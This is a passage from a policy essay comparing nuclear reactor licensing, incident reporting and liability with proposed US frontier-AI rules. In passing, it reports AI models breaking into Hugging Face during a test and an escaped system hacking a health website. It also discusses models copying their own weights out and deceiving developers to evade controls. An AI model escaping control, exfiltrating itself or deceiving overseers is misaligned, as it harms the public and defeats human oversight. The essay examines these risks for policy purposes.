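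1/30 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/750,000.

Analysts add up thousands of such sequences. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first full study of this kind, published in 1975. His team found that small leaks threatened the core more than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and four years later a small leak caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

A common limit for existing plants is one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where one reactor running for a year counts as one reactor-year. The world has about 440 power reactors. If all of them were exactly at the limit, there would be

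440 ÷ 10,000 = 0.044 accidents a year,

or one about every 23 years.

The record is somewhat worse. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and three accidents have severely damaged cores at large commercial plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 6,700 reactor-years, or one every 15 years for 440 reactors. But if every reactor had always been exactly at the limit, the expected number would have been two. The chance of three or more would have been about one in three, so three accidents are too few to show that the limit was wrong.

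But Fukushima exposed a flaw in the method. Three cores melted there, bringing the total to five damaged cores, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The three meltdowns were not independent, because a tsunami flooded generators and electrical equipment for several reactors at once. Multiplying 1/50 by 1/50 is correct only if the generators fail for separate reasons. Suppose a flood large enough to disable both generators and cut the outside supply comes once in 1,000 years. Then the yearly chance of core damage from flooding alone is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the entire limit. In 2008, engineers at the company that owned Fukushima calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, far above what the plant could withstand, but the company did not act on it.

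### Why nobody can calculate this for a frontier model

Engineers estimate a generator's failure rate from thousands of test starts, but they cannot divide an AI model's weights into parts to test separately. Nobody can yet list all the sequences of events that might lead from an ordinary task to a disaster. Some start with people trying to misuse the model, who change their methods when one fails. Altman told the Security Council that a 10 percent and a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe were both unacceptable, but he gave those figures as examples and had not calculated them as Rasmussen calculated his.

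Operating experience doesn't provide the number either. Under a standard statistical rule, it takes about 30,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year. A million copies of a model running for two weeks add up to more than 38,000 years, but those years aren't independent evidence because the copies have the same weights. A situation that makes one copy misbehave will probably affect all of them, as one wave reached all the generators. Developers would also have to restart the count for the next model, which may replace this one within months.

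There is also no agreed AI equivalent of core damage, which comes before the final harm. Engineers could count Three Mile Island as a core-damage accident even though it injured nobody. Californian law defines a catastrophic risk by the final harm, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

Regulators could still license AI, just as they licensed dozens of American reactors before Rasmussen's study. In those years, they named particular accidents, such as a large pipe break, and required the company to show that the plant had more than enough equipment to survive each one. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show, for instance, that a model could not copy its own weights out of the building. This approach misses accidents that nobody has thought to name, such as the one involving the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

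### What American rules require of AI companies

Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. It requires safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state.

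The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's term for all AI. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, a dedicated oversight team, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Steinbock objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

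Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies will also hire their own auditors, whereas a nuclear plant cannot choose or dismiss its NRC inspectors.

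| | Nuclear plant in the United States | AI rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case for safety | The company submits one, and the NRC must accept it | Large developers publish frameworks that no regulator has to approve |
| Outside checks | NRC staff, resident inspectors and INPO | Auditors under the Accord by 31 December, and yearly in Illinois from 2028 |
| Permission to start | Needed before building and before running | No law requires it |
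| Incident reports | Within hours, including near misses | Within 15 days in California, and 72 hours in New York from January |
| Liability | Compulsory insurance, and a cap | Ordinary law, with no special insurance or cap |

The incident rules differ from nuclear practice in what they cover as well as in speed. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it is arguable whether the company had to report it. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse hurt nobody either, but other operators needed to hear about it. One study in Hatz's review, by Alejandro Ortega, proposes that AI developers decide in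 advance which events they will report. That would help, provided they include near misses.

### Which proposals amount to a licence

Under a licence, a company has to wait for the regulator's approval. None of the state laws requires this, and neither does the Accord. New York came closest when its legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade companies to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though each company would have judged that risk for itself. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

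*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would check the models, and there would be no binding federal safety standards. The government could step in to stop a model, but a company that heard nothing could go ahead.
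- **MONITOR Act.** Independent organisations would check the models here too, but nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

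Only MONITOR would create a licence in the strict sense. Nuclear licensing begins before construction, whereas MONITOR would require approval only at release. Approval at that stage would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out during an internal test. SAFE AI would put the check earlier. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability, and in effect forbid fully automated AI research. It is therefore stricter than MONITOR on the points that matter most for frontier AI, although it is not formally a licence. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

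Another bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Reactors have had this ability from the start. At Three Mile Island it worked at once, but half the core still melted because used fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Similarly, an AI developer could shut down every copy on its own computers and still have no control over a stolen one.

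Groups campaigning for AI safety want Congress to go further than the Accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and the freedom for states to add stricter rules. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). None of the three proposals now in Congress would override stronger state laws.

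### Who pays after an accident

In the 1950s American companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and no insurer would cover the worst case. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which capped what the industry could owe the public and guaranteed that money up to the cap would be there. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how it works today. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, so the two layers together provide

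$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5 percent surcharge on the contributions can raise this to about $16.3 billion. Congress decides who pays for any damage beyond that. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

The system has never faced a large claim. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* notes that they advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and that some families returned what they had not spent. Fukushima, by contrast, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics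 call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay to insure against its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get their money faster and more surely than they would through an ordinary lawsuit. Both are right, but the critics' point applies to accidents whose damages exceed the cap, and the supporters' to smaller ones.

The shared contributions also give each owner a reason to care how the others run their plants, because each may have to pay for an accident at somebody else's. The writer Aashish Reddy considers this effect useful for AI, but AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. If the six that agreed to hire auditors under the Accord had to provide $16.3 billion between them, each would owe about $2.7 billion.

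The case for capping liability is weaker for AI companies than it was for reactor owners, because AI companies have built their industry without a cap. Compulsory insurance is easier to defend. Several large American insurers asked state regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, so victims may find that nobody is covered. However, insurers would have to price catastrophe coverage without the risk estimate that regulators also lack. Responsibility is also harder to assign than in a nuclear accident. Radiation can usually be traced to one plant, but a harmful act by an AI model may involve the developer, a company that adapted the model and the user who gave it instructions.

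The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, argues that AI is risky but manageable if courts apply the ordinary law on negligence and criminal fraud to the people who build it. He sees a more immediate danger in letting those people write the rules. His essay was reposted by nuclear-news as *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). But in a negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness, and the company holds most of the evidence. Price–Anderson removed that burden of proof for the worst nuclear accidents, and a similar rule for AI would strengthen Stoller's approach.

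### Did nuclear licensing do more harm than good?

Opponents of AI licensing often cite nuclear power as a warning. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and a new round of orders in the 2000s. Most of the electricity those reactors would have produced came instead from fossil fuels, whose smoke kills people every year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. On that view, a regulator who delays a safe reactor can cause more deaths than an accident would, and one who delays an AI model that speeds up medical research might do the same.

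Regulation raised the cost of building nuclear plants, but it explains only part of the increase. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from costs such as engineering and supervising labour (*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, 2020). The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Reactor cancellations also began before the Three Mile Island accident, when demand for electricity slowed and interest rates rose. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but it lowered costs by repeatedly building similar designs.

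In March 2008, the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two new reactors. They received a licence four years later, in February 2012. Construction took another twelve years and finished in 2024, seven years late. The project cost more than $30 billion, while the owners had expected it to cost about $14 billion.

The evidence that licensing protects incumbents is stronger. NuScale, an American company with a new small-reactor design, spent more than $500 million preparing its first application for approval. An established manufacturer can reuse a certified design for each customer, but a newcomer has to raise that money before it has sold anything.

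Some critics suspect that the leading AI companies want regulation to keep out newcomers. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, argues that talk of superintelligence would give the companies an excuse to stop competing with one another and to get protection from Chinese rivals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a bill Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it even harder to stop a dangerous release. A weak bill is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation to keep out newcomers. Doctorow and Hashim would still agree that Anthropic should not write the law.

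Most of the AI rules limit this problem by exempting smaller companies. New York requires frameworks only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and FRONTIER's duties increase with the size of the developer. A small reactor company gets no such exemption. The drawback is that a small AI developer might one day train a dangerous model cheaply and fall below the threshold.

The American government has accepted much of the complaint about nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to an NRC rule that lets companies rely on earlier tests of a design by the Energy Department or the armed forces. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a further proposal, 553 pages long. Contested hearings often took years, but Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month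 Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year, chiefly because they will begin while the staff are still reviewing the plant. The safety standards stay the same, so at least some of the old delay was probably unnecessary.

The change to the independent advisory committee's role is harder to judge. The committee used to review every application, but it will now concentrate on novel designs and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who are among those who think the loosening has gone too far, warn in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that governments are weakening nuclear regulation to supply AI companies with electricity. The AI industry may therefore be helping to weaken a system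 that others want to copy for AI.

Regulators can be too lenient as well as too slow. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but after the owner objected, the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel lining to hold back the cooling water.

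For AI, the time a review takes is a bigger problem than its cost. Trump's order gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor, which may run for 60 years, but a frontier model may be replaced in less than 18 months. Belfield expected compliance costs to be a small fraction of a model's cost, partly because companies would train frontier models only once or twice a year, but companies now release new ones every few months. A regulator would have to license an AI model within weeks, probably by approving the company's safety methods once and then checking what is new in each model. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they certify a standard reactor design.

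### Can AI companies police one another?

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article in Live Science, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should learn from the nuclear industry without waiting for Congress. He calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another. If one races ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, and a disaster at one could ruin the reputation of all. He thinks the nuclear industry faced a similar problem and managed to regulate itself. He considers government regulation essential, but thinks the more urgent question is whether AI companies can act on their own before they lose credibility and end up in court. He mentions a case in Australia in which an AI system that had escaped control hacked a government health website.

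The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), *Hostages of Each Other*, describes nuclear operators accurately, because an accident at one plant can close others. After Fukushima, Japan closed all its reactors for a time and Germany immediately shut eight of its seventeen, though no German plant was at fault. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) finds that industry groups were key to making nuclear power and aviation safer. American reactors now produce about 90 percent of their maximum possible output, up from less than 60 percent around 1980. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules in the same years, and nobody can separate the two effects.

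But INPO had a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years with little effect before the NRC closed the plant in 1987. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board condemning the management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked once the government had stopped the plant from earning money. AI companies would start with peer pressure but without an agency that can shut down their operations.

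AI companies would also find it harder than nuclear utilities did to be frank with each other. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Pennsylvania about a faulty valve. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and an honest account of how a model escaped may reveal how its developer trained it. If they agreed to delay a release, they could break competition law, and Doctorow suspects they want an exemption from it.

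A reactor accident also harms the reactor's owner. The accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. That loss alone gave every other owner a reason to listen to INPO. An AI company whose model escapes and does damage still has the model and can keep selling it unless a court or regulator intervenes.

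Even so, some of INPO's methods could work for AI. Companies could lend each other inspectors, grade each other's security and circulate reports of near misses with the commercial secrets removed. The auditors due by 31 December could begin by collecting those reports. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safety of today's reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, training and oversight. AI companies don't have decades, but if they share their incident reports, they can learn from far more incidents in a year than nuclear operators can.
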